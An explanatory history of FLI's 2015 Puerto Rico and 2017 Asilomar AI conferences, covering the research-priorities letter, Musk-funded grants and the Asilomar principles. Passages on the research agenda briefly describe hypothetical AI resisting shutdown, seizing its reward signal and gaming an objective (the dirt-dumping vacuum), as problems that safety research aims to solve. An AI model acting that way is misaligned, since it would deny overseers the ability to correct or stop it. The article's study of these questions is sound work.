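# Anthony Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute's AI conferences of 2015 and 2017

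## The founding of the institute and the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

Anthony Aguirre is a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that tries to prevent powerful technologies, especially AI, from causing catastrophes. FLI held two early conferences on the future of AI. The conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015 led to an open letter on research priorities and a programme of grants. The conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 led to the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements on how people should develop and use AI. Aguirre helped to organize both conferences and now runs the institute.

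He came to the subject from physics. He took his doctorate at Harvard and then, according to the OECD's *Anthony Aguirre*, was a postdoctoral member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He has studied galaxy formation, gravity, the large-scale structure of inflationary universes and the arrow of time. According to Silicon Flatirons' *Anthony Aguirre*, he and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research in fundamental physics, in 2006, before FLI existed.

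FLI's *Our history* dates the institute's founding to May 2014, when it held a launch event at MIT. The panel included a Nobel laureate in physics and a Harvard geneticist (Future of Life Institute, 2014), so FLI's work was not yet limited to AI. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* names three founders besides Aguirre and Tegmark: Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who studied developmental psychology at Boston University. SuperSummary's *Life 3.0 Epilogue Summary & Analysis*, a study guide to a book by Tegmark, credits only Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark and Krakovna, probably because it shortens the list. *The Future of AI* (2015), a set of biographies FLI compiled for the Puerto Rico conference, describes all five as co-founders. The same five make up the board in the Future of Life Institute's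 *Our people*, which lists Aguirre as president and CEO.

### How far off AGI seemed

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, unlike a chess program or a speech recognizer, which can do only one. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people, and human organizations, across most of those tasks. An "intelligence explosion" is one way AGI could lead to superintelligence. A machine that is good enough at designing machines could improve itself, the improved version could do the same, and ability might increase faster than anyone could follow. The phrase comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. The worry, in the words of a TED talk transcribed on Amara, is "that the process could get away from us".

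In February 2025 Aguirre told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that when he, Tegmark and a few others began, AI "was just starting to work a little bit", AGI was "clearly decades away, if not centuries in some people's opinion", and the subject was "pleasantly abstract". By the time of the interview he thought AGI was closer, and his *Keep The Future Human*, published the following month, presents it as something humanity is on the brink of building. He may well exaggerate how remote AGI once felt now that he thinks it is close, so a forecast he wrote in those early days is a useful check on his memory.

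In *The Odds On AI* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge.org, Aguirre gave general-purpose AI (AGI) about a 1 percent chance of arriving within ten years and about a 10 percent chance within thirty. He meant a system that forms abstract concepts from experience, reasons and plans with them, and acts on the results. The essay was one of nearly 200 about machines that think that public intellectuals submitted that January, as Bensinger noted in *What to think about machines that think* (2015).

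Aguirre based his argument on evolution. Technological intelligence has arisen only once that we know of, and it took millions of generations of creatures interacting in a very rich environment. He suspected that an artificial agent would need not much less computation than evolution had used, an amount out of reach for many decades even if computers kept improving exponentially. To allow for being wrong, he set his published figures at roughly the probability that this analysis failed, multiplied by a probability closer to AI experts' estimates. He did not state either factor. For example, if the experts' figure for thirty years were 50 percent, his 10 percent would correspond to a one-in-five chance that the evolutionary argument was mistaken.

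The essay bears out his memory of the distance but fits "pleasantly abstract" less well. Aguirre thought it quite likely that the first AGI would be "insane". He argued that evolution had tested human minds into relative stability, whereas researchers would probably cobble the first AGIs together from components that barely worked together, many of them opaque. He mostly accepted that AGI would lead to superintelligence, though he thought progress might stall near the human level until somebody built something cognitively stable. He was impatient with people who dismissed the danger because they expected something else to happen. With stakes this high, he wrote, 99 percent confidence was not enough; nobody would have built the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, if there had been a 1 percent chance of it making a black hole that swallowed the world. He wanted researchers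 to use the time before AGI to reduce the odds of disaster. He did not want to stop AI development in general, and did not think anyone could.

Krakovna took much the same position, writing in the slides *AI risk* (2014, date uncertain) that human-level AI was "not imminent, but would be a big deal!" and that "we can do research now" to improve the odds of a good outcome. At least these two founders argued for starting early on a distant problem, and they took that argument to the people who built AI.

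### A closed meeting

"The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" ran from the evening of Friday 2 January to lunchtime on Monday 5 January 2015. It was the first conference held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), as Galef noted in *AI Conference* (2015). FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) states that the goal was "to identify promising research directions" that would help maximize AI's future benefits "while avoiding pitfalls".

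FLI admitted no journalists and invoked the Chatham House Rule. Under the usual form of that rule, people may repeat what they heard at a meeting but may not reveal who said it. FLI's version was stricter, saying that it would not share anyone's talks or statements without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) gives only "candid and constructive discussions" as the reason. The list of speakers suggests other possible reasons. DeepMind and Vicarious, two companies with ambitions to build human-level AI, had speakers in the same session on how and when it might happen, and Google's general counsel sat on a panel about who should pay when autonomous systems do harm. Academics also had reasons to be wary of headlines. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015), which appeared within weeks, opened with Elon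 Musk on stage at "a closed-door conference" and described the intelligence explosion as "an uncontrolled hyper-leap" in AI's cognitive ability.

Because of the rule, the public record is thin. The programme lists speakers for 17 talks, and FLI posted slides for 13 of them. The other four talks were by Musk, Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, and two law professors, Ryan Calo and David Vladeck. Comments from the floor are not public.

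### The programme

Saturday morning had one review talk on each of the conference's themes. Calo spoke on law, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on economics, the leading reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton on how and when people might create human-level AI, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley on the long-term future of intelligence. Each theme then had its own three-hour session, with a few short talks and a panel.

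| Session | Speakers | Panellists on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Economic impact (Saturday afternoon) | Andrew McAfee (MIT), James Manyika (McKinsey), Michael Osborne (Oxford) | Ajay Agrawal (Toronto), Erik Brynjolfsson (MIT), Robin Hanson (George Mason), Scott Phoenix (Vicarious) |
| Creating human-level AI (Sunday morning) | Demis Hassabis (DeepMind), Dileep George (Vicarious), Tom Mitchell (Carnegie Mellon) | Joscha Bach (MIT), Richard Mallah (Cambridge Semantics), Francesca Rossi (Padua), Richard Sutton (Alberta) |
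| Intelligence explosion (Sunday afternoon) | Nick Bostrom (Oxford), Elon Musk (SpaceX, Tesla), Bart Selman (Cornell), Jaan Tallinn (Skype) | Shane Legg (DeepMind), Murray Shanahan (Imperial College), Vernor Vinge (San Diego), Eliezer Yudkowsky (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) |
| Law and ethics (Monday morning) | Joshua Greene (Harvard), Heather Roff Perkins (Denver), David Vladeck (Georgetown) | Ryan Calo (Washington), Tom Dietterich (Oregon State), Kent Walker (Google) |

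The economists asked how to benefit from AI without doing too much damage to the labour market. On Monday the lawyers and ethicists discussed liability, military and financial systems, and crime committed by machines. To illustrate the liability problem, the organizers said that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads, the carmakers would face 16,000 lawsuits and receive no thanks from the 16,000 people they had saved.

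The organizers scheduled the contentious material for Sunday and divided it between the morning and the afternoon. In the morning, speakers were to discuss only whether human-level AI would come, when, and whether by ordinary engineering or by "whole brain emulation", which means copying the workings of a brain into software. The organizers left questions about machines' goals and about ethics until four o'clock. FLI did not explain the split, but a plausible reason is that it let people who built AI talk about feasibility without first having to defend themselves on safety.

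The afternoon session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Its questions were what outcomes were likely if an intelligence explosion happened, what people could do now to improve them, whether anyone could contain such a system, and whether "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals stay compatible with human welfare, was feasible. Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book on this subject, the year before. Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, had argued in 1993 that superhuman AI would end "the human era". They shared the session with Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who had written his doctorate on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. Wired singled out this session, though it covered only one of the four themes, and those of Saturday and Monday had little to do with an intelligence explosion.

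Both full days also left more than two hours after lunch for "free play/breakout sessions on the beach". A decade later, at another AI workshop, Aguirre told Filan that such events are usually less about the programme than about "who you can corner in various breaks".

### Who came

About 80 people attended, according to Conn's *2015*, FLI's review of its year. Google had the largest corporate presence. At least eleven participants worked for Google or for DeepMind, which Google had bought in January 2014. They included DeepMind's three founders (Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), the neural-network researcher Ilya Sutskever, and Google staff from law, public policy and communications. Established AI figures came from the universities, such as Russell, Sutton, Mitchell and Dietterich, who was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's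 main American scientific society. Others came from the small organizations that already worked on catastrophic risk: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The rest were economists, philosophers, lawyers and a few investors.

FLI bases its claim for the event on that mixture of people. Conn wrote that before the conference "relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety", and Aguirre told Filan that FLI got academics, non-profits, industry and a few policymakers talking "before any of them were talking to each other". Both are the organizers' own judgements, and Aguirre's is a little too strong, because the AAAI had already convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel's co-chairs, Selman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, helped with the Puerto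 Rico conference. But a gathering that brought DeepMind's founders, AAAI's president and Yudkowsky together in one hotel for three days was new, and Wired, which had no stake in the event, called it unprecedented.

### Aguirre's part

FLI's account of the conference lists two groups of organizers. The scientific organizing committee had eleven members: Brynjolfsson, Hassabis, Horvitz, Legg, Rossi, Russell, Selman, Shanahan, Suleyman, Tegmark and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Tegmark was the only founder of FLI on the committee. Aguirre was one of seven "local organizers", along with Chita-Tegmark, Krakovna, Janos Kramar, Richard Mallah, Susan Young and Tegmark, who was in both groups. Tallinn, FLI and the Cambridge centre provided the money and organizational support.

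FLI did not describe what either group did, so their division of labour has to be inferred. At scientific meetings, a committee of the first sort normally chooses themes and speakers, and invited guests take its members' names as a sign that the event is serious. FLI needed such a sign because none of its five founders held a post in AI research, and guests could easily have declined an invitation from two physicists and their friends to discuss superintelligence. The invitation was much harder to decline with the founders of DeepMind on the committee, along with Russell and Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Seven of the committee's eleven members also spoke or sat on panels. Horvitz and Norvig appear neither in the participants' biographies nor in the group photograph, which suggests that they lent their names and perhaps their advice without attending.

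Aguirre worked in California and Tegmark in Massachusetts, so "local" cannot have meant resident in Puerto Rico. It most likely referred to the work of hosting, such as invitations, travel, rooms and the timetable. There is no record of which of these tasks Aguirre handled. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* credits him with organizing the conference "through FLI", but it is a short third-party biography and adds no detail. The two lists are also incomplete. An entry from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) claims the role of "organizer / technical agenda author" for someone it does not name, so at least some of the intellectual preparation may have happened at Oxford.

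The published programme does not list Aguirre as a speaker or panellist. He may still have spoken, since the wording of the panel lists shows that they are incomplete and no name is given for Saturday's "Welcome". Most of the other hosts are also missing from the programme. Mallah is the only one of the seven local organizers who appears on it, and Tallinn is the only founder of FLI. The only task that FLI credits to Aguirre individually is taking the group photograph, which a colleague later edited to include him.

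## The research-priorities letter and the grants of 2015

Conn wrote that "essentially everyone" at the Puerto Rico conference had signed an open letter by the end of it. FLI announced the letter on 11 January 2015, in Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by that day, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge group that had supported the conference. Thousands of other people then added their names.

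### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argued that AI had begun to make money, so even small improvements were worth large sums, and that prospect drew more investment into research. AI would therefore probably affect society more and more. Yet researchers had worked mostly on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", with the aim that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

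The letter's tone is hopeful. The signatories thought that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and their only warning was an unexplained phrase about avoiding "potential pitfalls". They did not mention superintelligence or human extinction. They also did not ask anyone to slow down, as FLI would in its 2023 pause letter, or ask governments to regulate AI.

This vagueness made the letter easy to sign. Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about superintelligence, could sign it, and so could Selman, who said in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Selman said the letter's purpose was to calm public hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software digging too far into an applicant's private data. The signatures are therefore good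 evidence that AI researchers thought the subject respectable, but they don't reliably indicate how many were afraid.

Some news outlets reported the letter as a warning of doom anyway. Krakovna was alarmed by the coverage and told Popular Science that FLI had wanted to present AI researchers as "a community of responsible people". The magazine took her side against the BBC and CNET, but had to add an update after Musk promised $10 million for the research and talked about scenarios from which civilization would not recover. In the update, the writer conceded having underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

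Nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter by the time AI Magazine printed it in its winter 2015 issue, under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The count on FLI's website is now 11,251, which includes artists, filmmakers and futurists as well as experts. Early signatories included many of the field's leaders: Russell; the presidents of two of its main scientific societies; DeepMind's three founders; and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in neural networks. Musk was the 37th signatory, and Stephen Hawking also signed.

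Some critics still saw the effort as an attack on AI. In December 2015 Robert Atkinson, president of the technology think-tank ITIF, called its promoters Luddites. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that the goal was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation". They argued that the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer, and that without answers, local failures of control could reduce public confidence in AI and slow research. FLI did ask for one limit that year, in a separate open letter in July that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

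### The research-priorities document

The letter came with a longer paper of the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which lists research that people could start at once. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published the final version in AI Magazine. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) posted the paper as a preprint the following February and reported that over 8,000 people had signed the letter.

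"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" begins with economics. It proposes forecasting which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and studying possible government responses, from retraining to a basic income. Because "unemployment is not the same as leisure", it also proposes studying why some groups that did not need to work had flourished, with examples from ancient aristocrats to present-day citizens of Qatar. It suggests that GDP per person might be a poor guide to how well a heavily automated economy is doing.

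"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists several questions in law and ethics, including who should be liable when an autonomous vehicle does harm, and how such a vehicle should weigh a small chance of injuring somebody against near-certain and expensive damage to property. Another is whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work, given that it would need a precise definition of autonomy and a means of enforcement. The paper also covers privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists.

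### Verification, validity, security and control

The computer science research falls under four headings. Russell and colleagues treated self-driving cars as a natural test case for some of them. The example below uses a single car to illustrate all four, with invented figures.

**Verification** means proving that a system has certain formally stated properties ("Did I build the system right?"). The proof takes the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Suppose that ψ is "the car always stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle", and that φ is "the sensors detect every obstacle 100 metres ahead, and the brakes take at least 6 metres per second off the car's speed every second". A car that travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at rate a needs a distance of

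d = vt + v²/2a

to stop. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second, that is 12.5 + 52, or about 65 metres. The engineers can prove that the car meets ψ at this speed, provided they can also prove that its software brakes whenever the sensors report an obstacle.

**Validity** means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not also do things nobody wanted ("Did I build the right system?"). The assumptions may be false. On ice the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, which increases the stopping distance to about 169 metres, and the car crashes even though the proof is correct. The requirement may also be wrong. A car that stops dead on a motorway for every plastic bag satisfies ψ but causes pile-ups behind it. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much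 dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. No proof can rule out such mistakes, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

**Security** means preventing unauthorized people from manipulating the system. An attacker could make φ false by blinding the car's sensors, or rewrite the braking software so that the proof no longer applies. Verification helps because many attacks exploit bugs that a proof would have ruled out, but it protects the car only as far as its assumptions hold.

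**Control** means keeping people able to step in once the system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). If the car meets ice, it could hand over to the driver. But if the driver needs four seconds to look up and take the wheel, the car will have travelled 100 metres, the full range of its sensors. So the engineers have to work out when the car should ask for help and how it should hand over.

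Verification gets much harder when the software learns. Engineers can check ordinary software against a known machine, but software that drives a car has to work on roads its designers know only in part. The statistical guarantees available for learning systems mostly applied to unrealistically simple settings, and even there they needed "prohibitively large sample sizes".

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" applies the same headings in its second half to AI that learns as broadly as people do and outperforms them at most cognitive tasks. It gives no probability for such AI, but argues that any chance that is more than negligible justifies a modest investment, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Aguirre had reasoned similarly in his Edge essay, although there is no sign that he suggested this passage.

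Some of the problems are of a different kind at this level. A system that rewrites itself would need to prove that its successor is safe, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from proving in the obvious way that another of similar strength is reliable. A system that learns by seeking reward might take control of the reward signal. One possible remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes what people do and infers what they want. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell gave the example of a household robot that sees its owner grind beans and heat milk every morning and concludes that people value coffee.

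Control also becomes harder. A car with a powerful enough planner and the single goal of reaching the airport would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could not get there if it were off. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or changes to their goals. They acknowledged that these ideas were contested and quoted an earlier AAAI panel on its "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion.

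### Musk's donation and the grants

Musk told the conference that he would give FLI $10 million. The news became public on 15 January, when CSER (2015) added that most of the money would go to technical research. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Musk to show that the letter had persuaded him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

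FLI offered about $6 million of this in a first competition. Under the rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), small teams could apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and up to about $1.5 million was available for a centre on AI policy. Short proposals were due on 1 March and full ones on 17 May, and outside experts then reviewed them in confidence. Work that merely made AI more capable was ineligible. FLI gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". It was blunter here than in the letter, saying that general AI at or above the human level would be the biggest event in history and might also be the last.

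Nearly 300 applicants responded, by Kumar's count; the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives "over 300". Open Philanthropy, a funder that had recently made AI risk one of its priorities, thought that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. It added $1,186,000, partly because, according to its account of the grant, Musk's donation had to be paid out in equal yearly amounts, which made one- and two-year projects awkward to fund. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winning teams and a total of about $7 million. FLI's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists $6.5 million for 37 researchers. FLI does not explain the difference, but the July figure was a plan, so the lower one may be what it awarded. FLI kept the other $4 million of Musk's money for later.

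The projects followed the research-priorities document fairly closely. Three teams worked on machines that learn people's preferences by observation. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, and Dietterich studied how a learning system could detect situations its designers had not foreseen. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Outside computer science, Michael Webb of Stanford studied economic effects and Heather Roff studied human control of weapons. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* puts Roff's grant at $136,000 and the new policy centre's at $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total. AI Impacts, a forecasting project, received one of the smaller grants, $49,310, which allowed it to pay a part-time researcher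 for another year, as Grace reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015).

Much of this money went to people FLI already knew. Russell, Dietterich, Rossi and Roff had all been involved in the conference. The centre belonged jointly to the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, and Tallinn had co-founded both CSER and FLI. Such ties are hard to avoid in a tiny field. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the final panel meeting, thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality. It was paying for some of the proposals, so it was not a disinterested observer, but it did publish criticisms. It found fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI's information had led it to expect. It also thought that pressure to keep budgets small might have deterred some good applicants, and might partly explain why deep learning, already one of the most active areas of AI, was under-represented.

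### Whether these were the first grants

Aguirre told Filan that FLI "funded the first technical AI safety research grants back in 2015". Whether that is true depends on what counts as AI safety. The research-priorities document included the verification and security of software, and cited earlier programmes on both by DARPA, the American military's research agency. If such work counts, FLI's grants came years after the first, although DARPA's programmes were about software in general.

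Even on a narrower definition that covers only the safety of very capable AI, FLI did not pay for the first research. The same authors cited technical reports that MIRI's staff had written in 2014 on self-modifying agents and on giving machines human values. Fallenstein co-wrote some of them, so at least one of FLI's grants supported research that was already under way.

FLI was the first to hold an open competition for AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy called it "the first formal RFP [request for proposals] in this field" and the first set of grants meant explicitly for mainstream academic work. It also distinguished the new applicants from "the existing AI safety field". FLI staff reviewed that account before publication, so it is not fully independent, but it is more carefully worded than Aguirre's sentence and fits the other evidence. His claim is true if "grants" means money that any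 qualified researcher could compete for.

### Who wrote what, and Aguirre's share

Quanta Magazine credits Russell with drafting the letter. AI Magazine's recommended citation, Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), lists the first ten signatories as authors, but this looks like a cataloguing convention. FLI named Tegmark as the contact for questions. Popular Science mentions Selman as a contributor to both the letter and the research-priorities document. Several passages in the letter match the document's opening almost word for word, so the two probably had the same principal authors.

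The document's authorship is clearer. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark signed it and acknowledged "major input" to the first version from Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah. Dewey is also very probably the unnamed "technical agenda author" in the entry from the Future of Humanity Institute, which links to the document, since he was the only one of the three who worked there.

Aguirre is one of 18 people named in the paper's acknowledgements for "valuable feedback". His name comes first because the list is roughly alphabetical. He also signed the letter, and is 97th in the list of signatories printed in AI Magazine. That position is little guide to his importance, because FLI seems to have put the AI researchers at the top and its own founders near the bottom; Tegmark is 100th. No source credits Aguirre with writing any part of the letter or the paper.

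Aguirre's role in the grants is just as unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists him as a contact, along with the other four founders. Tegmark presented the programme to other researchers and announced the winners, and Dewey was "highly involved" in running the competition, according to a later review by Open Philanthropy. Aguirre had already founded a research funder, the Foundational Questions Institute, with Tegmark, so he may well have advised on how to run another, but there is no record of it.

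In 2015 Aguirre launched Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's forecasts of future events. Conn called it "something of an offshoot of FLI". Aguirre told Filan that anyone who hoped to steer the future needed some idea of what was likely to happen, though he had since found the site of "surprisingly little" use to FLI.

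## The Asilomar conference of 2017 and how its principles were made

In January 2017 FLI brought its grant recipients and a larger group of guests to Asilomar, a seaside conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. The recipients presented their results first, at a workshop on 4 and 5 January. The conference, "Beneficial AI 2017", opened with a reception on the evening of 5 January and ended at lunchtime on Sunday 8 January.

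The workshop had sessions on machines that learn human values, on verification and self-modifying systems, on control, and on governance, according to the schedule in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017). Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky sat on a "red-team" panel about what could go wrong with AGI. Many of the talks were mathematical. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, recalled that Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, joked that FLI had clearly succeeded in establishing a research field because the meetings had become boring.

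Aguirre was one of nine local organizers. This time he was also on the programme, joining Allan Dafoe of Yale and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project for the workshop's closing panel on prediction, which Tallinn moderated. Aguirre was a natural choice because he had co-founded the forecasting site Metaculus. FLI's schedule has no recording of the panel.

The conference had much the same plan as the one in Puerto Rico, with sessions on economics, human-level AI, superintelligence, and law and ethics, but about 160 people came, twice as many as in 2015. On the Saturday, a panel of nine discussed superintelligence. Metz (2018) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that each panellist in turn agreed that superintelligence was possible until Musk said "No", and that the audience laughed because everyone knew he thought the opposite. FLI again restricted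 what people could report, but posted videos of most of the talks with the speakers' permission.

The 2017 conference added an attempt to find out what the guests agreed on. FLI wanted "to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist", according to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that researchers had voluntarily suspended this work and met to agree on safeguards for resuming it. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the safeguards into guidelines for the research it funded. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that the meeting's legacy was its model of scientists governing themselves,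 more than any particular rule. Metz and GeekWire both mentioned the 1975 meeting in their reports on FLI's conference, but the parallel is loose, because the AI researchers had not suspended any work and no funding agency was waiting to enforce what they decided.

### From a pile of reports to 23 principles

By late 2016 many organizations had published opinions on how to manage AI, including the White House, Stanford University and the engineers' association IEEE. Lucas Perry, another of the local organizers, read the documents that FLI had collected and extracted the opinions in them. According to Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre then initiated a "marathon effort" to group similar opinions and cut the bureaucratic wording. The FLI team finished the job in long conference calls. It also added some influential views that people had expressed only in talks or informally.

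The first list was still full of ambiguities and contradictions. In the month before the conference, FLI sent it to the participants, asked for improvements and additions, and revised it heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most and came back with rewordings, new principles and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle. Aguirre, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark cut short their sleep and lunches to compile all this. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle, kept only those that at least 90% supported, and passed a sign-up sheet around the auditorium.

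Tegmark is a friend of Aguirre's, but the details are specific and he had no obvious reason to invent them. They show that Aguirre started the condensing and helped to process the feedback, but not whether he wrote any particular principle. Tegmark's book also describes Aguirre's part in 2015. Tegmark writes that FLI could set up its grant applications quickly only because he and Aguirre had spent a decade running similar competitions in physics. Minutes before Musk was due to announce his donation, he hesitated because publicity might distract from a rocket launch. Aguirre pointed out that the AI researchers did not want publicity either. They agreed that Musk would make the announcement without naming a sum, and that the audience would keep it secret.

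### What the 90% rule kept and removed

The 90% rule gave a small minority a veto. FLI did not publish the number of voters, but if 160 people voted, a principle needed 144 supporters, so any 17 objectors could remove it. One of Tegmark's favourites, "consciousness caution", failed this way. It advised against strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would have or need consciousness or feelings. The organizers tried many wordings and eventually replaced "consciousness" with "subjective experience", but it got only 88%, about three votes short on that count. The principle took no side on machine consciousness, but raising the subject apparently put some people off.

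Vague statements were more likely to pass, since people who interpreted them differently could all vote for them. Aguirre thought this vagueness was useful at such an early stage. One principle was that research should aim at "beneficial intelligence". He told Gizmodo that "we hope people will interpret it in many ways", as long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools as well as making them "better, stronger, and faster".

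The rule also applied to each principle separately, so it did not guarantee that 90% of the participants agreed with the whole list. If every principle had exactly 90% support and the objections fell at random, only about 9% of voters would have supported all 23 (0.9^23 ≈ 0.09). Actual agreement was higher. Some principles got over 97% support, and Tegmark writes that most participants felt comfortable endorsing the full list. But at least one person signed despite having doubts about parts of it.

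### What the principles say

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides them into three groups.

| Group | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Research issues (1–5) | Research goal, research funding, links with policymakers, research culture, race avoidance |
| Ethics and values (6–18) | Safety, transparency about failures, transparency in court decisions, responsibility, value alignment, human values, personal privacy, liberty and privacy, shared benefit, shared prosperity, human control, non-subversion of society's institutions, arms race in autonomous weapons |
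| Longer-term issues (19–23) | Capability caution, importance, risks, recursive self-improvement, common good |

The principle on race avoidance reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Suppose two companies are equally close to a valuable system, proper testing takes six months, and whoever launches first takes the market. Each company can win by skipping the tests if its rival runs them, and will certainly lose by running them if its rival doesn't. Each therefore has a reason to skip the tests whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that both tested. Neither can solve this by being careful alone, which is why the principle is about cooperation.

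The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, described the same trap in his Slate Star Codex post *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*. He added that the guests were mostly Americans and Europeans, who lacked comparable contacts among the Chinese and Russian researchers whose cooperation they might need. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, said in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017) that it is hard to give AI developers a common professional culture because, unlike doctors and lawyers, they have no licences or required training. Aguirre was more hopeful. He told Gizmodo that the Partnership on AI, recently founded by Google, Facebook and other large companies, might offer its members enough to offset the competitive disadvantage of sharing information.

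Under the value alignment principle, developers should design highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". "Assured" means that developers need evidence, not just good intentions. "Throughout" matters because a system that keeps learning may change after its release. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, told FLI that robots would not revolt but would "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do", which might not be what people really want.

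One proposed solution was a machine that treats its rewards as clues to what people want. Its model of human values would be uncertain, so it would have less reason to resist being switched off by someone who might have noticed a mistake. Alexander reported that the technical people at the conference thought this was possible, but only if researchers rebuilt reinforcement learning from the ground up. Even then, somebody would have to decide which values to use. Lin told Gizmodo that at Asilomar there was "little discussion of what these human values are".

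The capability caution principle states that, since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". It does not include a date for AGI or a claim that AGI is likely. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the principles, told FLI that the principle bothered him. He agreed with it as written, but thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and so distracted people from job losses and from terrorists' use of AI.

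Weld and FLI both read a good deal into the sentence. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, explained the principle as meaning that "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits", which is a much stronger claim than that nobody knows the limits. Others she interviewed supported the principle for different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wanted safety researchers to plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, whereas Guruduth Banavar of IBM did not want anyone to put artificial limits on progress. Aguirre came closest to replying to Weld when he told Gizmodo that "no current AI system is going to 'go rogue'" and that people should take the risks more seriously as AI became more capable.

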